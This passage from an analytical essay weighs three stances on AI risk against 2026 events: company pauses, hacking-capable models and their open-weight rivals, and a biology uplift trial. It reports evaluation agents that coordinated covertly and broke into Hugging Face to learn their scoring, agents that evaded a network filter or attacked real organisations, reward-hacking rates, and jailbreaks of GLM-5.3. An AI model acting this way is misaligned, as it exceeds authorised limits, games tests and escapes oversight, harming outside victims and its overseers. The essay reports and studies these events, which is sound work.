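*m*(1 − *r*).

Bostrom takes *m* to be 2.5 percent, which assumes that people have 40 years left on average. Carlsmith uses 0.75 percent, the share of the world's population that dies each year. For civilisation as a whole he uses 0.1 percent, a rough estimate of the yearly risk of a permanent catastrophe unrelated to AI. If *r* is 50 percent, the risk has to fall by 1.25 percentage points a year on Bostrom's figure, about 0.4 points on Carlsmith's mortality figure and 0.05 points on his figure for civilisation.

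If the risk starts at 30 percent and each year of delay removes a fifth of the remaining risk, the best delay is five years on Bostrom's figure, ten on Carlsmith's and nineteen for civilisation. The people who disagree most about how long a pause should last may agree about AI and differ over how much future generations count. Carlsmith thinks leaving future generations out would be a glaring moral omission.

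The same calculation weakens the position of some advocates of curtailment. By Carlsmith's figure, if the risk is only 1 percent, a sixteen-month delay harms people alive today as much as removing the entire risk would benefit them. Carlsmith criticises those who want a pause even at a risk of 1 percent or less, or who would end one only after a formal proof of safety. Removing the last small part of the risk may take so long that the delay does more harm than good.

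His greatest concern is that the rest of the world will keep changing during a pause. If weaker AI makes it easier to create a pandemic, *m* rises and the best delay gets shorter. If it improves medicine and biological defence, *m* falls and the case for waiting gets stronger. So the harm from delay depends partly on the contest between attackers and defenders, which would continue under a limit on new models.

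### Whether one company should stop alone

All the replies about laggards assume an agreement. In the autumn of 2026, people who accepted that the danger was real argued about what a careful company should do if there was no agreement.

Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, distinguishes two plans. Plan A is a global pause, hopefully for decades, which he thinks offers the best chance of survival. Plan C applies if the world fails to agree on a pause. Under it, the companies that take alignment seriously stay ahead, pause together on the brink of superintelligence, and "burn the lead" on safety research using very advanced AI. They release their system at the last moment before a less careful rival overtakes them.

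Alexander, who supports working for Plan A, opposes "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA), a position he attributes to a growing number of people who worry about AI. It holds that careful companies should stop even if the race goes on without them, that their employees should quit even if their company is better than its competitors, and that countries should restrict AI even if others don't. He thinks this would give up the fallback for little or no increase in the chance of a global pause.

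His conclusion depends heavily on how well Plan C would work. Suppose that humanity's chance of surviving is 95 percent with a global pause, 75 percent under Plan C and 50 percent if the careful companies have gone, and that the chance of a global pause is now 10 percent. Stopping alone would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a global pause to 60 percent. But if survival is 20 percent likely under Plan C and 10 percent without the careful companies, raising the chance of a pause to 21 percent is enough. (These figures are invented.)

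Alexander is an optimist by this standard. Zvi's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* reproduces an exchange in which Alexander gave a really good version of the plan at least a 90 percent chance of working and put his overall probability of doom at 25 percent. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. Zvi agrees that most of humanity's chance may lie in Plan C, but thinks reasonable forms of stopping would help even there. He also rejects the idea that building something dangerous is acceptable because somebody else would build it anyway.

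The AI safety researcher Irving (2026) argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. A company could stop its frontier training, move staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody followed. It could define the pause by its own teams and projects, which is much simpler than negotiating one definition for the whole industry. A company that pauses this way gives up less than one that drops out, and it gives rivals evidence that they may safely hold back too. In the stag hunt above, that evidence matters if it raises their estimate past 44 percent.

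Alexander prefers agreements in which each company promises to stop if the others do. Irving doubts that these are always easier to get than an actual pause. A company that made such a promise would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had stopped, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Plan C on moral grounds. He thinks it amounts in practice to the openly nationalist plan of winning the race, because in both cases people who consider themselves good accelerate to stay ahead of people they consider bad. He wants people to follow rules that would still work if their opponents followed them. A rule that allows the good side to race would lead to everyone racing, because every side can believe it is the good one.

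Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander's answer that his first choice has always been a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second a pause among the companies that care most about alignment. He accepts that these companies might fail to agree on one. That risk is serious, since Plan C asks companies to race until the moment when stopping is most valuable to humanity and most expensive to them.

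Employees who quit lose whatever influence they had inside the company. But Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September before his stock options vested, reached a large audience. Kim reports in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that his posts accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" drew more than 100 million views. The episode is better evidence that quitting can raise awareness than that awareness leads to a pause.

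### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This makes sense if the point of a lead is to allow time for safety work, because a company with no lead gains no time by stopping. But it also means that Anthropic is not committed to pausing when the race is closest.

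Rodriguez describes a 2025 change to OpenAI's safety framework that allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Both companies nevertheless stopped some work between July and September 2026, as their own posts and news agencies reported:

| Company | What preceded it | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its agents broke into Hugging Face in July | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
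| OpenAI | The break-in, and signs that Astra was extremely good at hacking | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | It found that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests | Outside hacking evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI | On 20 September an agent in training got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it was confident of new safeguards |

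The Associated Press linked the September pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed US government sites, while the Press Trust of India reported that the chatbot incident triggered it.

The pauses show that companies can stop expensive work quickly, which some opponents of curtailment had doubted. But each company stopped in response to failures of its own systems, and only for as long as it thought necessary. Neither made its pause conditional on the other stopping, so the pauses did not test whether one company's restraint leads another to do the same. Rodriguez praises OpenAI's decision to pause its largest run but notes that OpenAI later released Astra, although outside testers had told the company they could not determine whether the model was safe.

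Even a pause of several weeks is much shorter than the four to seven months by which open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking, so the pauses gave defenders little extra time. Releases also continued, and by 19 November Zvi's *AI #195* listed new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

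## A test of all three: the hacking-capable models of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that was unusually good at hacking and gave it only to selected defenders. Less than five months later, anyone could download a Chinese model that matched it on at least one test. Between those two events, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into another company's systems. These events bear on all three stances, because solutionists expect defences to arrive in time, quietists expect institutions to absorb such shocks, and advocates of curtailment expect controls on release to come too late.

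### What the closed models could do

Anthropic's model was Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers its performance on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, a test AISI later used to measure the open-weight lag. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

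In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the same model finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, chance alone would give the later version of Mythos Preview at least this large a lead over the earlier one nearly one time in five, even if the two were equally good. But the later version also finished a second simulated network, which the earlier one had failed to do, so the improvement was probably real.

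The attacker started with access to these undefended networks and faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it was inside their networks.

AISI also estimates the length of the longest hacking tasks that the best models complete 80 percent of the time, measured by the time a human expert needs. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat both trends. AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend, partly because it had only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

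### Who got access

Anthropic shared Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for trusted defenders of important software. According to an Anthropic post, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before malicious actors had similar models.

Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reproduces a social media post summarising a study of 13 large American firms in the programme, which gives some idea of how much the head start helped them. Compared with 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not join, the 13 disclosed about 120 percent more flaws, or some 36 extra per firm each month. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the gain was only about 40 percent. The smaller figure is more believable because the firms are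 more alike. It may be a little too low, since outside researchers who had hunted for flaws in the 13 firms' products moved on to other companies' software, which would raise those companies' counts. Both figures count disclosed flaws, which had not necessarily been repaired.

The restriction did not keep the ability scarce for long. By the summer, UK AISI and CAISI had counted four publicly released closed models that had finished the 32-step attack. Customers, however, got these models with the developers' safeguards switched on.

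OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-6 Astra. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company said Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for hacking in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking functions.

Later tests help explain OpenAI's caution. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a tougher simulated network that AISI built with the American security company SpecterOps, without planting a route for an attacker to find. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, which took about a third as long.

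AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human or AI team was responding to intrusions, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small and, unlike most companies' networks, did not rely on cloud services. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

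### Whether an open-weight equal appeared

If AISI's lag of four to seven months holds from April, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026.

Kimi K3 arrived slightly early but did not match the best American models. Moonshot released it on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In the joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, it finished the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. It averaged 17 steps, close to the February model Opus 4.6, while the best American models averaged 28.5. The lag was little more than three months counting from the first time a closed model completed the attack, but about five months based on average performance.

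Even one success in ten may be enough for a criminal. A company would not rely on a tool that usually fails, but an attacker can try again or move on to another victim. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance, ten attempts would succeed at least once 65 percent of the time, and thirty attempts 96 percent. In practice, defenders might notice the failed attempts, which would lower these odds.

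Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has a better claim to match Mythos Preview. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and published the weights two weeks later, just under five months after Anthropic's announcement. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, Z.ai presented the release as a challenge to restricted access and argued that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools. It also promised to audit selected open-source projects.

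Fasano and colleagues wrote that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so other testers' results matter too. Kumari (2026) gives the figures behind Anthropic's claim in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* covers an evaluation by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Mediafax relays a WIRED story about tests by the evaluation company Vals, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports on a test by the Israeli firm A Security.

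| Tester and source | Task | Best open-weight result | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, in Kumari | Complete attacks on known flaws in Chrome | GLM-5.3, 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview, 56 of 410 |
| Irregular, in Qazinform | Multi-stage operations | GLM-5.3, 3 of 13 scenarios | 9 of 10 and 12 of 12, in separate evaluations |
| Vals, in Mediafax | Breaking into two simulated company networks | DeepSeek, 73% of objectives | GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, about 81% |
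| A Security, in Infosecurity Magazine | Finding 14 planted flaws in web applications | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 93% per run | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 86% per run |

Anthropic's result is a tie, since a difference of six successes in 410 attempts could easily be chance. The A Security result is also close to a tie, because 93 and 86 percent of 14 flaws differ by only one flaw. That test also left out the restricted models, so it compares open models with those an ordinary customer can buy.

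The gap is larger in longer operations. GLM-5.3 completed fewer than a quarter of Irregular's scenarios. In the harder of the two Vals scenarios, where the attacker had to get through one company's network to reach another's, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek met 21. So an open-weight model caught up within the predicted window at attacking single programs, but GLM-5.3 was still well behind the leading closed models at running an attack across a whole network.

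Memorised code may also have inflated some results. Irregular found that code GLM-5.3 had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 percent of its successful runs on tasks that involved finding flaws in open-source code. A model that does well on such a test may be worse at finding flaws nobody has reported. But Kumari writes that Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to find previously unknown flaws, including several in a browser.

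The safeguards differed more than the abilities did. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple methods that never worked on safeguarded Claude models. Irregular's testers encountered no refusals. Closed models have weaknesses too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for models from xAI and Google. Those companies can fix their models for every user at once, which Z.ai cannot do.

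In another of Anthropic's tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built a working attack from two publicly known browser flaws. This took only 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 in model fees.

### Whether attacks increased

Attackers were using AI this way before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a large espionage campaign, which Anthropic reported in autumn 2025, that AI conducted almost entirely by itself. It also mentions reports that by mid-August 2026 suspected Chinese actors had used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country. Booz Allen, a consultancy that works on cyber defence, benefits when governments take the threat seriously. Both campaigns happened before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, so neither is evidence of what those weights changed.

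Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, noted in early autumn that GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month with little public evidence that much had changed. He also claimed that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos itself in April, the world would have been "more or less fine".

A rush of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software then followed, in what people called Black October. At the end of that month, Lambert (2026) returned to his claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He cited a Wall Street Journal report that emergency cyber teams were under strain, and a major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, though he did not put much weight on the incident because the crypto industry has a very long history of hacks.

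A disclosure is a report of a flaw, usually made so that the maker can repair it. Disclosures would surge if defenders were making good use of the new models, but also if they were racing to keep up with attackers. Showing that GLM-5.3 increased the harm would require figures for successful attacks and losses before and after late August, and a way to tell which attackers had used it. That is difficult because people who have the model can run it on their own machines, where no company keeps a record.

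Causing harm also takes more than finding a software flaw. Lambert describes a test in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to make a web page that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. A criminal would still have to get victims to visit the page and profit from their files before Firefox's developers fixed the flaw.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attackers at Hugging Face were AI agents that OpenAI was running in a hacking evaluation. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. By 20 July OpenAI had found that its own agents were probably responsible and had moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

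METR investigated independently and published its findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. If so, the agents attacked Hugging Face to better understand a test, which is close to the behaviour of the paperclip robot that Narayanan and Kapoor imagined.

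The harm was limited, so on Apollo Research's scale the incident counts as a deviation rather than bounded loss of control. It didn't depend on how many parties held such models, because OpenAI controlled the agents throughout, at least formally. Neither a ban on open weights nor stricter rules about which customers can use a model would have prevented it.

AISI, the British government's testing body, had a similar incident two weeks later. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine evaluation. In 10 of 122 runs of one hacking challenge, agents had acted without permission against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI catalogued 19 such actions and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Together with the three breaches during Anthropic's badly configured tests, this suggests that the problem lies partly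 in how testers isolate hacking agents, not only in one company's carelessness.

OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training and building the test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target. Hugging Face, which had used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, drew a different lesson. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system which stops one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls that overstated. Hugging Face is an unusual victim because it hosts AI models and its staff know how to run them. A hospital without that expertise could download the same model and gain little from it.

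### Predictions and later readings

In April a solutionist would have expected restricted access to give defenders a useful head start. Anthropic relied on this argument when it chose a limited release, and warned in its April announcement that similar abilities would soon spread to other actors, which they did. Defenders used the head start to find thousands of flaws, but it lasted less than five months, and it is unclear from these events how many organisations had installed the fixes by the time GLM-5.3 arrived.

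The break-in at Hugging Face is harder for solutionists to interpret. They can call it an early warning, since it did limited damage and OpenAI reported that Astra later passed the test that came out of it. But they could say the same of any failure short of a catastrophe. For this to count as a prediction, solutionists would have had to say beforehand what kind of failure would come too late to be a warning, for example a break-in that the victim discovers before the developer does, as happened here.

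Quietists had reason to expect that attacks would increase gradually and that companies would adapt. Lambert took this position on open models, and said that those who feared open weights had made "a falsifiable prediction" of unprecedented harm and were likely to be wrong. After Black October he conceded that he should have said more precisely what he meant by "fine". He now uses it to mean a costly period of turbulence in which software companies change how they work, and admits that anyone who had not expected such a period would find the word too mild. This wider meaning makes his claim consistent with events that would have been hard to reconcile with his earlier wording.

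Narayanan and Kapoor, also quietists, had earlier argued against policies that depend on keeping AI in few hands, and GLM-5.3 bore out their doubts about how long a restriction can last. Lawfare, a site about law and national security, made a similar point when the latest Kimi model was still version 2.7. It noted that the free Kimi 2.5 had performed competitively on structured hacking tasks about two months after the closed models it was compared with, though it was worse at discovering and exploiting flaws. Neither argument shows that the spread of these models is harmless.

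Lambert collected some of the strongest warnings from April. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos Preview fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Zvi wrote that the model would give attackers ways into essentially all software and that the result "would be chaos". People can hold these views without wanting a halt, but the case for curtailment depended on predictions like these.

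The months after GLM-5.3's release don't show that the warnings were wrong, because the warnings concerned a model reaching attackers in April, when defenders had barely started looking for flaws. GLM-5.3 reached attackers in late August, after Glasswing's participants had worked through thousands of them. The same objection applies to Lambert, who inferred from GLM-5.3's quiet first weeks that publishing Mythos in April would have been fine. The calm may have been due to the restriction on Mythos, to attackers' slowness in learning to use GLM-5.3, or to the danger being smaller than people feared.

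Advocates of curtailment can therefore say that the head start prevented the disaster. That is plausible, but they did not have to commit to this explanation before August, and it supports restricting release more than limiting development. The break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence for them, because they had argued that building and testing powerful systems is dangerous even before release, and OpenAI's agents got out during a test. The harm was small, so the break-in does not settle their claim about catastrophe.

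George Kurtz, the head of the security company CrowdStrike, has objected that curtailment would leave existing models in circulation. A cap on training would not recall the copies of GLM-5.3 already in use, and every organisation would still have to defend itself against people who use them. Kurtz's company sells that defence, but he is right, and a government that adopts curtailment to deal with hacking also has to pay for resilience.

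A limit could still matter for the next increase in capability. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the hardened network that both Astra models always took over, so an enforced limit between those two levels would have left defenders facing much weaker models. Haigh expects open-weight models with hacking abilities comparable to Astra's to become available during 2027. A lag of four to seven months after Astra's release in September would mean they arrive between January and April. The NCSC already advises organisations to install security fixes within hours instead of days.

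## What evidence could tell the stances apart

People on all three sides could explain the hacking events of 2026 afterwards, and few had to change their minds. Evidence can distinguish the stances only if their supporters say beforehand what they expect. That is difficult because each stance combines claims about the world with a judgement about what matters.

People who agree on every fact can still disagree about policy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, gives the example of a government official and a venture capitalist who may accept the same forecast of AI progress but weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently. No experiment on an AI system would resolve their disagreement, so the first step is to identify the claims that an experiment or an event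 could refute.

Quietists claim that advanced AI adds little to the harm people can already do, and that organisations will correct its errors in time. Solutionists and advocates of curtailment both claim that it could cause a catastrophe, but they disagree about whether fixes will be ready. Curtailment also depends on governments being able to enforce a limit. Evidence can bear on these claims, but not on opinions about how much future generations count or whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity.

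### How to weigh an observation

The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable an observation is under one hypothesis as under another. If the ratio is 1, the observation doesn't help choose between them. If it is 10, the observation multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis against the second by 10.

Suppose a powerful open-weight model has been public for a year and damage from crime, sabotage and accidents has not risen markedly. Using invented numbers, this outcome might have a probability of 0.8 if the quietist claims are true, 0.5 if the solutionist claims are true and 0.2 if the curtailment claims are true. It would then be 4 times as likely under the quietist claims as under the curtailment claims, and 1.6 times as likely as under the solutionist claims.

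After the year, a person's confidence in each stance's claims should equal the starting probability times the probability of the observation if those claims are true, divided by the sum of the three products. Someone who began with equal confidence in all three should now give the quietist claims a probability of (⅓ × 0.8) / 0.5, or 53 percent.

| Claims | Probability of the quiet year | Confidence afterwards, from an equal start | Confidence afterwards, from a start of 10%, 20% and 70% |
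|---|---|---|---|
| Quietist | 0.8 | 53% | 25% |
| Solutionist | 0.5 | 33% | 31% |
| Curtailment | 0.2 | 13% | 44% |

A person who was 70 percent confident in the curtailment claims should therefore still consider them the most likely, but with much less confidence than before. The curtailment claims get 0.2 rather than zero because many advocates of curtailment expect the worst harm to come from models that do not exist yet.

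If damage had risen markedly instead, the probability of that result would be 0.2 under the quietist claims, 0.5 under the solutionist claims and 0.8 under the curtailment claims. Someone who started with equal confidence in all three would end at 13, 33 and 53 percent. Their confidence in the solutionist claims stays at 33 percent either way, so a year of damage figures is a reasonable test between quietism and curtailment, but for this person it does not test solutionism.

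The method works only if people choose the probabilities before the year begins and define a "marked rise" numerically, such as losses from cybercrime 30 percent above trend. Otherwise a quietist can look back on a bad year and call it the turbulence he always expected, as Lambert came close to doing in October. People can also easily count the same evidence twice. If a second quiet year were independent of the first, it would move the person who started with equal probabilities to 69, 27 and 4 percent. But both years may be quiet for the same reason, such as criminals being slow to learn how to use the model.

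### What each side expects to see

| Observation | Quietists expect | Solutionists expect | Advocates of curtailment expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight lag | Short, with little harm as a result | Long enough for fixes and defences to arrive first | Short, unless governments control chips and publication |
| Uplift to novices | Small, even as models improve | Growing, but offset by safeguards and defences | Growing until amateurs can do what now takes an expert |
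| Harm after a powerful model's release | No lasting rise | A rise that ends as defenders catch up | A rise that defenders cannot reverse |
| Alignment fixes in the next generation of models | They last, like other engineering fixes | They last, with some repair | They fail, or work only in tests |
| Limits on development | Widespread evasion | Companies accept short delays, which are enough | Most developers obey if inspectors can check |

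The lag between closed and open-weight models hardly distinguishes quietists from advocates of curtailment, since both expect it to be short. It matters most to solutionists, who need time for their defences. Evidence on uplift and harm after models are released better distinguishes quietists from the other two groups. The main test between solutionists and advocates of curtailment is whether alignment fixes hold up.

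UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, which relays a TechCrunch story, gives some recent evidence on alignment fixes. Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models, measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring to get a high mark without doing the task. The rate across 25 scenarios was 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. It was 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, both closed models, and open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. Leading developers can evidently make this fault rare in new models, as solutionists expect. But solutionists also need other developers to adopt the fixes, and many had not.

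The evidence on whether companies obey limits is more about releasing models than developing them. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first gave GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners because the US government had asked for time to assess it, then released it to the public on 9 July. Anthropic had also complied with a similar request in June, but a short delay does a company little harm. Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), based on a Reuters story, notes that the accord six companies signed at the White House in September has no formal enforcement mechanism. Nobody can learn much about whether companies would obey limits on development until a government imposes one.

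Evidence about whether developers would cheat on curtailment bears only on whether it is practical. If every developer cheated, curtailment would be a poor policy, but AI would be no less dangerous.

### A trial of AI help in a biology laboratory

Uplift is the only row of the table that researchers have tested in a large randomised experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2025 on whether language models help beginners with the laboratory skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The experiment used a harmless virus that carries a gene for a fluorescent protein.

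The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. All received four hours of training in using AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

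Each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks. Participants worked alone on five tasks, from accurate pipetting to producing the virus. They were given no protocols and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. Hong and colleagues had registered the main outcome in advance as completing the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

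| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Main outcome, as the design assumed | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Main outcome, as experts and superforecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Main outcome, actual | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Cell culture, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Cell culture, those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the main outcome was not statistically significant, and with only nine successes in total it was unlikely to be. The AI group did better in four of the five tasks, although only the cell-culture result among regular attenders was significant. AI users also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

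Hong and colleagues decided after the fact to pool the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, because so few people had finished. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might reduce a novice's chance of success by about a quarter or multiply it by more than two and a half.

The result favours quietists, but only slightly. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial like theirs had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. Such a trial would therefore find no significant effect about 64 percent of the time if AI doubled the odds, and at least 95 percent of the time if AI made no difference, assuming the usual statistical threshold. The likelihood ratio is about 1.5, which would move someone from even odds to 60:40 in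 favour of no difference. If the alternative is a tripling, the ratio is about 3.5 and the odds move to 78:22. The AI group's better progress through the individual steps is weak evidence in the other direction.

The likelihood ratio between the stances is closer to 1 than these figures suggest, because few advocates of curtailment based their case on the models of 2025. Someone who expects disaster from a much stronger system could also have predicted this result. The trial is the strongest evidence against the view that those models would already make novices dangerous.

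### Why models from 2025 limit the result

The participants used models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. For DNA assembly, AI users submitted their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to get them right, because the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the transcripts with colleagues from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. They confirmed that the models frequently gave incorrect advice and found that models from 2026 do better.

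This undermines a common explanation for the result, that novices lacked tacit knowledge (practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot easily get from text). Better advice would not help much if that were the only obstacle, but wrong advice was another, and developers are removing it.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the laboratory trial with a study of computer-based biology tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a paper on measuring how much AI helps with weapons of mass destruction, that study had 57 novices and, like the trial, used models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4. Models of the same generation therefore helped far more with computer tasks than with laboratory work. Participants in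 both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Newer models also have gaps. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41 percent of the marking criteria. Their scores rose with one-sentence hints, which suggests that the agents had the knowledge but did not see when to apply it. A novice couldn't supply such hints. But planning new research is harder than following a known procedure, so a low score here does not show that 2026 models would be poor guides for a beginner.

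No comparable laboratory trial of the 2026 models seems to have appeared. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small exercise in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus, without doing any laboratory work, using either the company's new model, Beam, or Kimi K3. Reflection admits that the result was not statistically significant, yet concludes that neither model offers novices material help. The study is too small to support that conclusion, and comparing two models can show which helps more but not whether either helps. Reflection says it is now running laboratory trials.

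People's impressions of whether AI helps them can't replace a trial. During the eight weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with it became less convinced that it did. Sarma and colleagues cite a similar result from a METR experiment, in which experienced programmers worked 19 percent more slowly with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster.

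### A quiet period fits all three stances

When nothing terrible happens, quietists conclude that the danger was small, solutionists conclude that safety work is succeeding, and advocates of curtailment conclude that the dangerous models have not arrived yet.

A quiet year is weak evidence. By the earlier formula, even with 200 holders and no remedy, a year has an 82 percent chance of being quiet, and in the quietist setting it is almost certain to be. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.2, so one quiet year moves even odds to 55:45 in favor of the quietist setting. Ten quiet years would move them to 88:12, but nobody can wait that long to choose a policy.

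Alarming events can be just as hard to interpret. In October 2026, about 400 scientists, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set standards for containing AI models, citing cases in which models had escaped badly isolated tests and broken into outside systems. Habertürk's *Bilim insanlarından yapay zekâ için uluslararası denetim çağrısı* notes that LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with both men, did not sign. He blames the incidents on engineering errors and does not see them as an existential threat. The incidents fit both readings, since a badly built test can let out a system that is also dangerous.

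Counts of attempted attacks, thefts of model weights and AI agents leaving their test environments are more informative than the absence of a disaster, because these smaller events happen often and should become more common before a catastrophe. The register of serious security incidents proposed in the scientists' letter would help with this count and would eventually be public.

### Successful prevention looks like a false alarm

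If a warning leads people to act and the action works, the harm never comes and the warning looks mistaken. People still argue about whether programmers averted a disaster at the start of 2000 or whether there was never much to avert.

The same argument is likely to follow current spending on biological defence. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. If nobody uses AI to build such a weapon in the next ten years, quietists will have some reason to call the money wasted, and the lab's supporters some reason to call it well spent.

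A quiet year is much weaker evidence for quietism when it follows heavy spending on defence, and people can estimate the difference. In the worked example, a quiet year had a probability of 0.2 under the curtailment claims, which gave a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of quietism. If strong defences raised that probability to 0.7, the ratio would fall to about 1.1.

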